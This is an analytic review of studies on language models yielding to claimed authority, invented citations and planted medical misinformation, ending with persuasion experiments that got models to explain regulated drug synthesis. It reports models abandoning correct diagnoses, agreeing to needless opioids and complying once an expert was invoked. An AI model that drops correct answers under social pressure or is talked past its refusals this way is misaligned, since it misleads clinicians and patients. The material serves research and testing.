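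Repeatedly claiming a medical title had little effect on GPT-4o's answers. Zhu and colleagues disputed each of its 216 correct answers with the same message ten times in a row. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 8.3% of cases when the user claimed to be a senior physician, compared with 22.7% when the user claimed no title. After ten rounds, it was right in 94.0% of cases with the senior physician and 86.6% without a title. However, the message without a title expressed disagreement twice, while the physician's message did so only once, so the title itself may not have made GPT-4o more likely to keep its answers.

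In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect with a test called MED-STRESS. They selected 800 medical questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly, then had a user press each of nine models for three rounds. By the third round, GPT-4o had abandoned 16.2% of its correct answers when the user only asked it to check its work, and 96.2% when the user claimed to be a senior doctor and then the chief of medicine.

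By the third round, the user claiming to be chief of medicine was also naming a wrong diagnosis, ordering the model to adopt it and threatening to report it for incompetence. Two other users proposed wrong diagnoses without claiming any rank. GPT-4o abandoned 63.1% of its correct answers when one of them used a spurious argument about physiology, and 58.1% when the other warned that the patient could die. The rate was 33 to 38 percentage points higher with the chief of medicine, and some of that difference may be due to the order and the threat. Zhu's senior physician did none of these things, which probably explains most of the conflict between the two studies.

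Models that first gave the right diagnosis did not always keep it under pressure. GPT-4o initially answered 97.9% of the MED-STRESS questions correctly but kept only 41.5% of those answers on average across the four kinds of pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93.8% correctly and kept 92.2% of those answers. Larger models did not always keep more of their correct answers, since Qwen3-30B kept 58.3% and the smaller Qwen3-4B kept 80.4%.

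In Ping's trials, users who disputed a correct answer got the model to change it 9.0% of the time when they called themselves physicians, compared with 5.1% for laypeople. Ping and colleagues report this as 2.62 times the odds, after adjusting for differences between questions and models, but the raw rate less than doubled. Medical students succeeded 8.2% of the time and nurses 5.8%, so the models did not simply follow seniority. Questions about risk factors and how common a disease is had a failure rate of 16.6%, while no other category exceeded 5.5%, so a tester could make the same model look safe or unsafe by changing the mix of questions.

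### Five chatbots and a radiologist's opinion

In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) tested five chatbots through their public websites, which is closer to testing a deployed system than sending questions straight to a model. They wrote 200 cases in Turkish about diseases of the mouth and jaw, half of them with an image. The chatbots had to name a diagnosis without being given options.

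Each case came in three versions. The first contained no suggestion, the second suggested a wrong diagnosis without a source, and the third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. Two specialists had checked that every wrong diagnosis was plausible for its case. The share of correct diagnoses was as follows.

| Chatbot | No suggestion | Unattributed wrong suggestion | Radiologist's wrong suggestion |
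|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% |
| All five | 58.8% | 47.8% | 35.5% |

The unattributed suggestion is the control, like the gardener in a matched test. It reduced accuracy by 11.0 points, and crediting the suggestion to a radiologist reduced it by another 12.3. The 12.3 points may slightly overstate the effect of the radiologist's authority, because the unattributed suggestion was also worded more tentatively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 20.5 points in total, but only 6.0 of them were due to the radiologist, so most of its loss came from accepting suggestions from anyone.

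Many studies count only correct answers that turn wrong, which misses some of the harm. Gemini 3 adopted the radiologist's wrong diagnosis in about 51% of the cases it had first answered correctly and about 66% of the cases it had already got wrong. Changing an answer that was already wrong doesn't lower the model's accuracy, but a dentist who sees the chatbot give the radiologist's diagnosis may still take it as an independent second opinion.

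The chatbots' stated confidence gave little indication of whether their diagnoses were right. On average it fell from 89.6% with no suggestion to 76.7% with the radiologist's suggestion, while accuracy fell almost twice as far. With the radiologist's suggestion, confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong diagnoses. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in high-risk cases involving a physician with a perfect record, where GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 91.5 after wrong decisions and 92.0 after correct ones.

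Geduk and colleagues submitted each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much a chatbot's answers vary by chance. The specialist who graded the answers had also typed in the questions and knew which version each reply belonged to. A second specialist regraded 600 replies and agreed on 95.7% of them, but could also see the versions. Only a very large grading bias could produce a 23-point drop.

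### A false recommendation in a hospital note

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries, according to Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. The study also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short scenarios written by physicians.

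Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that language models accepted about 32% of fabricated medical information overall, almost 47% when it appeared in a hospital note, and 9% when it came from Reddit. They also agreed more often when a user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the advice. The study tested nine models according to the press release and 20 according to Reuters.

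The gap between 47% and 9% may not be due only to the hospital's authority, because the notes and the Reddit posts contained different false claims. The Reddit claims were common myths, and a model may have learned from many public corrections that they are false. A matched test would put the same false recommendation into a discharge summary and a Reddit post. Even without that comparison, the result for hospital notes is worrying because models often fail to challenge one false sentence in an otherwise genuine record.

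### How a wrong answer reaches a patient

A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, or to none. Geduk and colleagues illustrate their scoring with a chatbot that mistakes an ameloblastoma, a tumour that invades the jawbone, for a central giant cell granuloma. Surgeons often remove less tissue for a granuloma, so this mistake could leave part of the tumour behind. A wrong dose can cause harm in fewer steps, because a nurse or patient can act on the number directly. There are even fewer steps when a chatbot handles prescriptions itself, like the one in Utah.

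The studies of authority claims did not track whether wrong answers reached patients, but research on clinical use shows how they could. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where an AI assistant gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of patient encounters, most often for unsuitable medication. Clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those encounters, or nearly one in 20 of all encounters. Follow-up found no patient who suffered as a result. False claims of authority did not cause these errors, but clinicians would have no obvious way to distinguish them from errors that such claims did cause.

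Patients can also press for harmful treatment without claiming any expertise. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in the role of an emergency doctor, with a simulated patient demanding unnecessary care. The models had the relevant guidelines in their instructions, but they agreed to opioids for ordinary back pain in 27.2% of conversations and to a needless CT scan for a headache in 44.0%. Individual models ranged from never agreeing to always agreeing. A model that prescribes an opioid to someone who claims to be a consultant might have done the same for a persistent patient, so testers should check both cases.

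An error can gain credibility when it enters a record. Suppose a junior doctor tells an AI assistant that the consultant thinks a patient's chest pain is acid reflux. The consultant never said this, but the assistant stops suggesting heart disease and writes "reflux" in the summary. The next doctor reads the diagnosis in an official hospital note, which doesn't show that it came from the junior doctor's claim. A model that later reads the note is in the same position as the models in Mount Sinai's study.

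*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a test of 20 model configurations using increasingly forceful false claims about ten health records. One claim cited a doctor named in the record. Larger models resisted the claims much better than small ones, but even the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 occasionally accepted one.

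A physician may catch a mistake in the model's answer, but may also abandon a correct diagnosis because of it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that an assistant that cited medical literature made physicians more accurate on average, but that physicians gave up correct answers when the assistant was wrong and its evidence seemed to support it. A false opinion from a supposed specialist could therefore mislead the model and, through the model's well-presented answer, the doctor.

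### When the specialist is right

As the exam results suggested, a model that defers to genuine experts may gain more than it loses. Zhu's results point the same way. Take the cases where GPT-4o and a specialist disagree and one of them is right, and let *p* be the share in which it is the specialist. If the specialist gives both a title and a rationale, GPT-4o accepts 97.8% of the valid corrections and 38.7% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy on these cases changes by

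0.978*p* − 0.387(1 − *p*)

which is a gain whenever *p* is above about 0.28. With a title and no rationale, the threshold is only about 0.12. A competent specialist would surely be right in more than 28% of such disagreements.

The thresholds have to be higher in practice. The 38.7% is an average over all the wrong options, whereas a real specialist's mistakes would be more plausible and probably more persuasive. The calculation also treats every error as equally serious, although missing a heart attack is far worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. If the specialist is an impostor, *p* can fall to zero. Genuine specialists can still make mistakes even when a login check keeps most impostors out.

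A model that resisted every clinician would also be harmful. In another test, Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own wrong answer next to a physician's right one, with each labelled by source. GPT-4o kept its own answer about 70% of the time, whichever came first. Without the labels, it chose the right answer in 34.8% of cases, compared with about 30% with them.

Ideally, a model would respond to a clinician's reasons rather than their rank, and GPT-4o partly did. In the single-turn test, a medical student who gave a valid explanation corrected 58.0% of GPT-4o's mistakes, while a specialist who gave no explanation corrected 36.4%. But the model also accepted almost a third of the fabricated rationales, so it would need to get much better at checking an argument against the patient's symptoms.

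### Training a model to correct false premises

Developers can make models more resistant to pressure, but this sometimes makes them harder to correct. Xiao and colleagues wrote a standing instruction to change a diagnosis only in response to new clinical facts. With this instruction, GPT-4o kept 92.8% of its correct answers under pressure, up from 41.5%, but the small Llama-3.1-8B kept only 8.0%, up from 1.6%. The researchers then trained Llama on conversations in which a stronger model had kept its correct answer under pressure, and the trained version kept 99.8% of its correct answers. But when models trained this way started with a wrong answer and were given valid evidence, they corrected it only 59.7% of the time. With a rival method, models corrected it 98.0% of the time but were much easier to mislead.

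Medical training alone does not seem to help. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model specialised for medicine, kept 7.2% of its correct answers in MED-STRESS. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, cites the EchoBench test, in which specialist medical models such as LLaVA-Med accepted wrong suggestions about images more than 95% of the time. Claiming to be a senior physician was the most effective trigger. The best commercial model in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reversed a correct answer in 46% of trials.

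Training aimed at false premises has given better results. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model that answers questions about brain scans, built using nearly a million imaging studies from the University of Michigan's hospitals. Clinicians who tried early versions found that the model tended to agree with unsupported assumptions in their questions. In response, the team paired questions about one patient's scan with a radiologist's report on another's, so the questions assumed findings that were often absent. They then trained the model on answers that corrected the assumption and described what the scan did show.

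Zhao and colleagues then tested Neuro-VL on 246 MRI studies that showed either a glioma, which is a type of brain tumour, or an infarct, which is tissue killed by a stroke. Neuro-VL interpreted 95.1% of the scans correctly when the question included the correct diagnosis and 90.2% when it included a wrong one. GPT-5.4 interpreted 99.6% and 44.5% correctly. GPT-5.4 could have scored 99.6% by copying the diagnosis from the question, so that score is weak evidence of its ability to read scans. When questions about 320 normal scans assumed a serious abnormality, Neuro-VL avoided inventing one 95.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for GPT-5.4.

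Neuro-VL scored 4.5 points lower than GPT-5.4 when the supplied diagnosis was right and 45.7 points higher when it was wrong. The corrective examples may not fully explain this resistance to wrong diagnoses, because Neuro-VL also learned from a vast number of scans that GPT-5.4 never saw, and a model that reads images well can rely less on the user's opinion. The misleading questions also assumed a diagnosis without attributing it to a senior neurologist or a hospital committee. Zhao and colleagues could test whether such an attribution matters by adding one to the same questions.

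## Invented citations and invented research

Citing a paper is also a claim of authority, because it implies that published research supports a statement. Models meet citations in users' questions, in documents that search tools fetch and in text that other models wrote, and some of the cited papers don't exist. In the health trials by Ping and colleagues, citing an invented journal article had only a small effect and sometimes made models harder to mislead. Larger tests with more subjects had less reassuring results, although it is harder to tell what they measured.

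*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) introduced FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false statements. About 47,000 came from FEVER, a collection of short claims based on Wikipedia, and the rest paired science exam questions with wrong answers. The researchers gave three models each statement on its own, with a random citation, and with the citation closest to it in subject. A typical citation attributed the statement to experts at a well-known publication such as *The Lancet*. The table shows how often the replies contained false or made-up content (hallucination).

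| Model | No citation | Random citation | Citation on a similar subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

Even GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models Mao and colleagues tested, made slightly more errors with random citations than with plausible ones. Their figures therefore don't support their suggestion that plausible citations work better on stronger models. A bigger limitation is that every statement they tested was false.

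### Four combinations of claim and citation

Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, added true claims and real citations. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains 220,564 prompts built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. (An unrelated benchmark, also called *AuthorityBench* (2026), tests how well models judge the authority of sources.)

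AuthorityBench has a factorial design. It varies whether the claim is true and whether the cited publication exists, and it tests every combination. This gives four cells of about 55,000 prompts each, and the benchmark also includes every claim without a citation as a baseline. Here are the four cells for a harmless claim about octopuses, which have three hearts.

| Claim | Real publication cited | Invented publication cited |
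|---|---|---|
| True: "An octopus has three hearts" | Shows whether a citation disturbs a correct answer | Shows whether a bad citation makes the model reject or distort a fact |
| False: "An octopus has five hearts" | Shows whether a real publication can lend support to a falsehood | Shows whether an invented publication can do the same |

FalseCite covers only the bottom row, where the claims are false. Suppose a model becomes more likely to reject any claim that comes with a citation. It will reject the false claim of five hearts more often, so a tester who uses only false claims will record an improvement. It will also reject the true claim of three hearts, but only the top row can reveal this error. Comparing the two columns shows whether the model responds differently when the cited publication exists.

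The design can also reveal an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. If *E* is the error rate in a cell, the interaction is

(*E*(true, invented) − *E*(true, real)) − (*E*(false, invented) − *E*(false, real))

Suppose invented citations raise errors on true claims by 10 percentage points and lower errors on false claims by 10, compared with real citations. The average effect is zero, but the interaction between citation type and whether the claim is true is 20 points.

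### More errors on true claims

Khurana and colleagues ran three small models on the full dataset and four others on a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts. All seven made more errors on true claims when the claims came with an invented citation.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | Reported increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 22.29 |
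| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 19.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 14.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 10.20 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 3.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 3.66 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 3.23 |

For the three small models, the reported increase differs slightly from the gap between the columns, probably because the researchers calculated it from the full dataset's baseline. The paper also calls this combination the worst condition for every model, but in its own figures two models had higher error rates on false claims with no citation at all than they have in the table. Those rates were 42.2% for Gemma 3 4B and 19.4% for DeepSeek V3.2.

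Some of the baselines are odd. When no citation was given, Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on almost a third of true claims but only 17.0% of false ones. Ignorance alone seems unlikely to explain this difference. Many claims were exam questions turned into stilted sentences, and some of the errors may come from the wording or the grading.

When claims were false, an invented citation lowered the error rate by 13.85 points for Llama and 6.52 for Claude, and also lowered it for GPT 5.4 mini. The error rate rose for both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, by up to 4.57 points, and hardly changed for DeepSeek. Khurana and colleagues measured these changes from "the no-citation baseline", presumably the one for false claims. If they meant the baseline for all claims, Claude's error rate on false claims would have risen from 17.0% to 18.1%.

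Llama's results look more like suspicion than deference. If every error on a true claim was a rejection and every error on a false claim an acceptance, Llama accepted about 79% of true claims and 40% of false ones without a citation, and about 56% and 26% with an invented one. A model that trusted the citation would have accepted more claims of both kinds. Llama also became somewhat worse at telling true claims from false ones, since the gap between the two rates shrank from 39 points to 30. Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure", but the invented citation seems to have made Llama, and probably Claude and GPT, less likely to accept a claim.

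The warning was partly justified. "According to this paper, an octopus has three hearts" makes one claim about octopuses and another about a paper, and the second is false if the paper doesn't exist. The best reply would confirm that an octopus has three hearts and question the citation. The grader could give only one yes-or-no verdict per reply, so it may have counted some justified objections to the citation as errors about the fact. Testers could avoid this by grading the fact and the citation separately.

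### Real papers that don't support the claim

AuthorityBench counts a citation as "real" if the publication exists, even if it doesn't support the claim. The science and medicine citations came from different datasets than the claims, and in half of all pairings the citation was deliberately taken from a different field than the claim.

General knowledge had a more serious flaw. Its claims came from FEVER, which is based on Wikipedia, and Wikipedia articles don't have an author, journal and year to cite. The researchers filled these in from the science, law and medicine citations. A true sentence about a pop group could therefore carry the details of a paper on heart disease and still count as a true claim with a real citation. Khurana and colleagues marked these citations as mismatched and warn readers about them, but general knowledge still has no usable comparison between real and invented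 citations.

General knowledge was also the field with the most striking results. When a true claim came with an invented citation, the error rate was 77.9% for Llama, 77.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.9% for GPT 5.4 mini. These figures come from the invented citations, so the filled-in details don't directly affect them.

They do affect another of the paper's main findings, that real citations also raised errors on true claims. Errors rose in six of the seven models, by between 2.77 points for DeepSeek and 15.57 for GPT 5.4 mini. About a fifth of the claims were general knowledge, and a 50-point rise in errors on those claims alone would raise the overall rate by about 10 points. The experiment therefore can't show whether citing a paper that supports the claim makes models less accurate, which is what developers of search-based assistants would most like to know.

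### Legal claims, famous journals and the place of the citation

Citations had the smallest effects on legal claims, and many of the changes were not statistically significant. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the formal style of legal citations makes models demand better evidence. They also suggest that low baselines left little room for errors to increase, but a low error rate leaves more room for an increase. DeepSeek still made errors on 35.7% of legal claims when the citation came from another field, compared with 7.0% when the citation was also legal.

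To test whether prestige mattered, the researchers drew journals and other outlets from a list of 480, with 120 for each field divided into four tiers. Error rates with invented citations differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. By contrast, the rank of a named physician or lawyer made a large difference in the exam studies. However, the citation error rates seem to pool true and false claims. If a famous journal made a model accept more of both, errors would fall on true claims and rise on false ones, and the two effects could cancel out.

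The form of the citation mattered more than the journal. Across 40 templates, error rates differed between formats by 4 to 17 points. Opening the sentence with "According to" and the source was one of the two worst formats in five of the seven models. Giving only a surname and a year was the safest format in six, and sometimes brought errors below the baseline. A tester who used only one template could therefore get a much better or worse result than the average. The age of the paper and the region an author's surname suggested made little difference.

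### How far to trust the judge

Khurana and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so they used a judge model, Qwen3-8B, to mark each one as hallucinated or not. They gave it the reply, the correct label for the claim, and details of the source.

To validate a judge, testers take a sample of outputs, have people label them, and compare the labels with the judge's. The raw share of agreement can be misleading. If 95% of replies are fine, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

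κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Suppose a judge and a person each mark 30% of replies as hallucinated. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

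Khurana and colleagues had two language-processing researchers label 1,500 replies, and report a kappa of 0.83 and 90.7% agreement between the annotators. It is unclear whether the kappa compares the judge with the people or the two people with each other. With yes-or-no labels, 90.7% agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.82, so the two figures probably come from different comparisons. If the kappa compares the two people, it shows that they understood the task in the same way but is not evidence about the judge.

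Even a good kappa leaves open whether the judge makes the same mistakes in every cell. Let *e* be the true share of bad replies, *s* the share of bad replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good replies that it wrongly marks as bad. The measured error rate is

*r* = *s e* + *f* (1 − *e*)

If *s* and *f* stay the same with and without a citation, grading mistakes make the effect of the citation look smaller than it is. If they change, those mistakes can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the citation has no effect on the model, and 13% of replies are bad with or without it. The judge catches 90% of the bad replies in both conditions, but wrongly marks 4% of good replies as bad without a citation and 8% with one. The measured rate of bad replies then rises from 15.2% to 18.7%, an increase of 3.5 points, which is larger than the one reported for DeepSeek. The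 judge would have to be far more biased to produce Llama's 22-point increase.

The 1,500 replies are too few to settle this. Spread evenly over seven models and five conditions, they come to about 43 per combination, which would leave the estimate of the judge's accuracy in each combination uncertain by about 9 points either way. Testers who want to rely on small effects need to check more replies in the combinations they compare.

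FalseCite used a weaker judge, GPT-4.1, which correctly identified hallucinations 75.2% of the time on a separate benchmark. When Mistral-7B credited *The Wall Street Journal* with a report about a basketball team that the newspaper had not written, the judge passed the reply because the claim about the team seemed correct. Mao and colleagues had instructed the judge to base its decision on the claim when it couldn't check the citation. A plausible citation may influence a judge just as it influences the model under test.

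### Trials of bowling balls and poisons

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave models altered research rather than just the name of a source. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts with 203 questions that medical reviews had answered from randomised trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with the abstracts or full texts of the trials. The researchers replaced the treatment throughout the question and the trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance, and left everything else unchanged.

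Nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, answered the questions with and without the trials. Without the trials, the models chose "uncertain" more often, so they had some ability to recognise that the treatments were implausible. With the trials, they mostly gave the answer that the original research supported for the genuine treatment, even when a bowling ball had replaced the drug. Telling the model that it was an experienced clinician made no difference. Even when the instructions encouraged scepticism, every model's "uncertain" answers rose by an average of less than 13 percentage points compared with the genuine treatments.

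Whether this is a failure depends on how the question was worded. The models had to compare outcomes "given these studies", and "higher" can be an accurate report of what a document contains. Accepting a made-up word is also reasonable, since new drugs often have strange names. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the documents they receive, and don't claim to know where the limit lies. But the models treated poisons much like made-up words, which is hard to defend. A careful reader could report the result and add that the treatment is poisonous, so something must be wrong with the document.

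The models' written reasoning shows how rarely they did this. When given the trials, they gave no sign that anything was wrong in up to 80% of replies about toxic substances. Some models noticed a problem but explained it away. One, for example, decided that a SIM card might be a flat and possibly absorbable material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the reasoning into categories, and people who checked 70 of its decisions found 90% correct. Because the sample was small, its true accuracy could be between about 81% and 95%, which is good enough for a result this large.

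Mo and colleagues also examined how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" in altered trials. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's internal representations of real treatments from those of everyday objects. After about six mentions in the altered trials, the classifier consistently labeled the toaster a treatment. It did not do so when the researchers inserted the word into random sentences from other trials. The result covers only one word in one model, but it suggests that a long document that repeats a false premise may mislead a model more than the single line used in most tests of authority claims.

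Two fixes made a pair of small models only slightly more cautious. In one, another model first flagged implausible evidence, and in the other, the model answered from its own knowledge before it saw the trials. With either fix, the models still tended to follow the evidence, even when the prompt included a statement that the evidence violated common sense.

### A disease that researchers made up

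The tests described so far all took place inside a prompt. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, put invented research on the public internet to see whether chatbots would find it and treat it as real. She and her team made up bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they began in early 2024 with two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

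In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to rank such sources highly. She also made the hoax obvious to anyone who read the papers. She gave the lead author a name that translates as "the Lying Loser", wrote in the methods section that the whole paper was made up, and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements.

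Smithsonian magazine reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the condition. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when people only described symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, then suggested bixonimania after the user had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

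For their earliest answers, the chatbots probably found the posts through live web search, although she presents the project as a lesson in how training data shapes a model. The first blog post appeared in March 2024 and the first preprint in late April, and developers usually take months to turn new web pages into a trained model. If the chatbots did rely on search, developers could have reduced the problem by changing how their products select and label sources, without retraining the models.

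The project was a demonstration and had no baseline. Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, and a chatbot might describe any disease-like word just as confidently. A matched test would ask about a second invented disease that nobody had written about online. The answers to people who only described symptoms are better evidence, because a chatbot could hardly have produced the name unless it was in its training data or search results. They still don't show that the fake university mattered. To test that, the team would have needed one invented disease described only in blog posts and another described in preprints as well.

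People also cited the fake preprints without checking them. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 real patients with dark circles around their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM), and found that those with more severe darkening spent more time on screens. In discussing this result, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the fake preprints. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper in March 2026. For more than a year, a chatbot looking for better evidence than a preprint could have found the disease in a peer-reviewed clinical study, which had none of the jokes that showed the original was fake.

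Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients to keep the hoax as harmless as possible, but she could not control who would repeat it. To test how a search assistant handles invented research, testers can put the documents in a private collection that only that assistant can search, and delete them afterwards.

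## Claims of expert approval and requests a model should refuse

People also cite experts to get help that a model would normally refuse. Meincke, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and their colleagues tested this in two studies based on Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion: authority, commitment (agreeing to something small first), liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (hearing that others do the same) and unity (a sense of shared identity).

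In 2025, Meincke and colleagues held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, half of them using one of seven principles of persuasion. Compliance averaged 33.3% without a principle and 72.0% with one. In 2026, they held 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and compliance averaged 35.3% without a principle and 51.3% with one. Press reports mostly repeat these averages, but six of the seven principles have nothing to do with expertise.

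### Authority on its own

The results for authority alone look quite different from the averages.

| Request | Model | Compliance without the expert | Compliance with the expert | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult the user (2025) | GPT-4o mini | 31.9% | 72.4% | 40.5 |
| Explain how to make a regulated drug (2025) | GPT-4o mini | 4.7% | 95.2% | 90.5 |
| Explain how to make one of six regulated substances (2026) | Three newer models, pooled | 25% | 35% | 10 |

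In the 2025 study, authority raised compliance across the two requests from 18.3% to 83.8%, making it more than four times as likely. This increase of 65.5 percentage points was larger than the 38.7-point average for all seven principles. In their online summary of the study, Meincke and colleagues wrote incorrectly that authority made the model 65% more likely to comply. In the 2026 study, authority raised compliance by 10 points, less than the seven-principle average of 16.

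The 2026 authority figures pool 18,000 conversations across models and substances. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, so authority raised it in each of the three models. Two of the 21 increases were not statistically significant, and either could be an increase from authority.

The researchers changed the requests, the grading and the way they introduced the expert between the two studies, so the drop from 65 points to 10 can't be credited entirely to better models.

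### An expert who approves and an expert who asks

In the 2025 authority test, researchers told the model that either a famous AI developer or a man who knew nothing about AI had promised it would help. They ran each version 1,000 times per request.

The 2026 role-play cast the model as a chemistry student. The famous scientist in it only wanted an answer, as the stranger in the control did, and she did not approve anything.

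Neither study tested users who claimed to be experts themselves. If a user says she is a pharmacist, that would, if true, explain why she needs the information. Passing on an AI developer's promise doesn't explain this, because the developer has no special knowledge of chemistry. The promise matters only as a hint about what the model is allowed to do. A login check could confirm that the user is a pharmacist, but not what somebody once told her.

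Models may respond very differently to a user who claims expertise than to a user who reports an expert's opinion. Seo and colleagues found that, on factual questions, the user's own claimed expertise made almost no difference, while a reported expert's opinion made answers noticeably worse. Some claims about the user's profession even make models refuse restricted requests more often. The 90-point increase is therefore not a basis for predicting what happens when a user types "I am a chemist".

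### The same request with seven controls

The 2025 study used a separate control prompt for each of its seven principles. All seven controls asked how to make the same drug and none was meant to be persuasive, yet compliance ranged from 0.7% for the bare question to 99.9% for a version that opened with friendly small talk. These changes in wording thus had a larger effect than mentioning the famous developer did.

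This also changes what the 33.3% average for the controls means. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the controls as simply asking for the forbidden thing, but only one of the seven did so. When the user simply asked, GPT-4o mini gave the insult 18.8% of the time and the drug instructions 0.7% of the time, or about 10% on average.

This problem affects the authority result for the drug request less than most. Since the model almost never complied with the bare question, the man's ignorance of AI can't have lowered compliance much, and nearly all of the increase must have come from the description of the expert. But the result covers only one sentence about one famous person. When Meincke and colleagues tried three other insults and two other drugs in another 70,000 conversations, the average increase across the seven principles fell to 28 points.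 Only commitment worked reliably across requests, and the order of the other principles varied from request to request.

Testers can check whether a result depends on one particular phrasing by writing each claim in several ways. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects sycophancy, compared requests for reassurance with two paraphrases of each. On one dataset, the original wording raised sycophancy by 0.224 and the paraphrases raised it by 0.198 on average, so the effect wasn't limited to the original wording. In a much larger study, *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (2026), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues gave 20 models unsafe medical orders, either in neutral terms or with one of six kinds of social pressure, and wrote each kind of pressure in three ways.

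### Did the models learn deference from human text?

Meincke and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, where titles and credentials often come shortly before words of agreement. A physician gives an order, for example, and a nurse carries it out. A model that has picked up this pattern will be more likely to continue with agreement when the prompt mentions an expert:

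P(agreement | request, expert) > P(agreement | request, layman)

Later training may strengthen the habit, because people who rate a model's replies tend to reward polite and cooperative ones. The researchers call this the most plausible explanation but do not claim to have tested it. The inequality only restates their result, so support for the explanation has to come from predictions that simpler explanations don't make.

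The two versions of each paired prompt are about equally long, which mostly rules out the simpler explanation that any additional text makes a model less careful.

Plausibility is harder to rule out as an explanation. An expert's involvement may make a request look legitimate, in which case the model is inferring something about the request rather than imitating people who defer to experts. The 2026 control for social proof presented the question as normal university coursework and named no authority. It got 57% compliance, compared with 35% for the famous scientist. The prompts differed in other ways too, but an ordinary setting can evidently produce more compliance than a famous name.

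The scientist may also have benefited from being familiar. To test unity, the researchers replaced the same stranger with the student's sister. Compliance rose from 23% to 45%, more than twice the increase for the scientist, although being a sister implies no expertise in chemistry. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, reports that the rate rose from 6% to 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one steroid. Perhaps a stranger asking about drugs looks more suspicious than someone the student knows.

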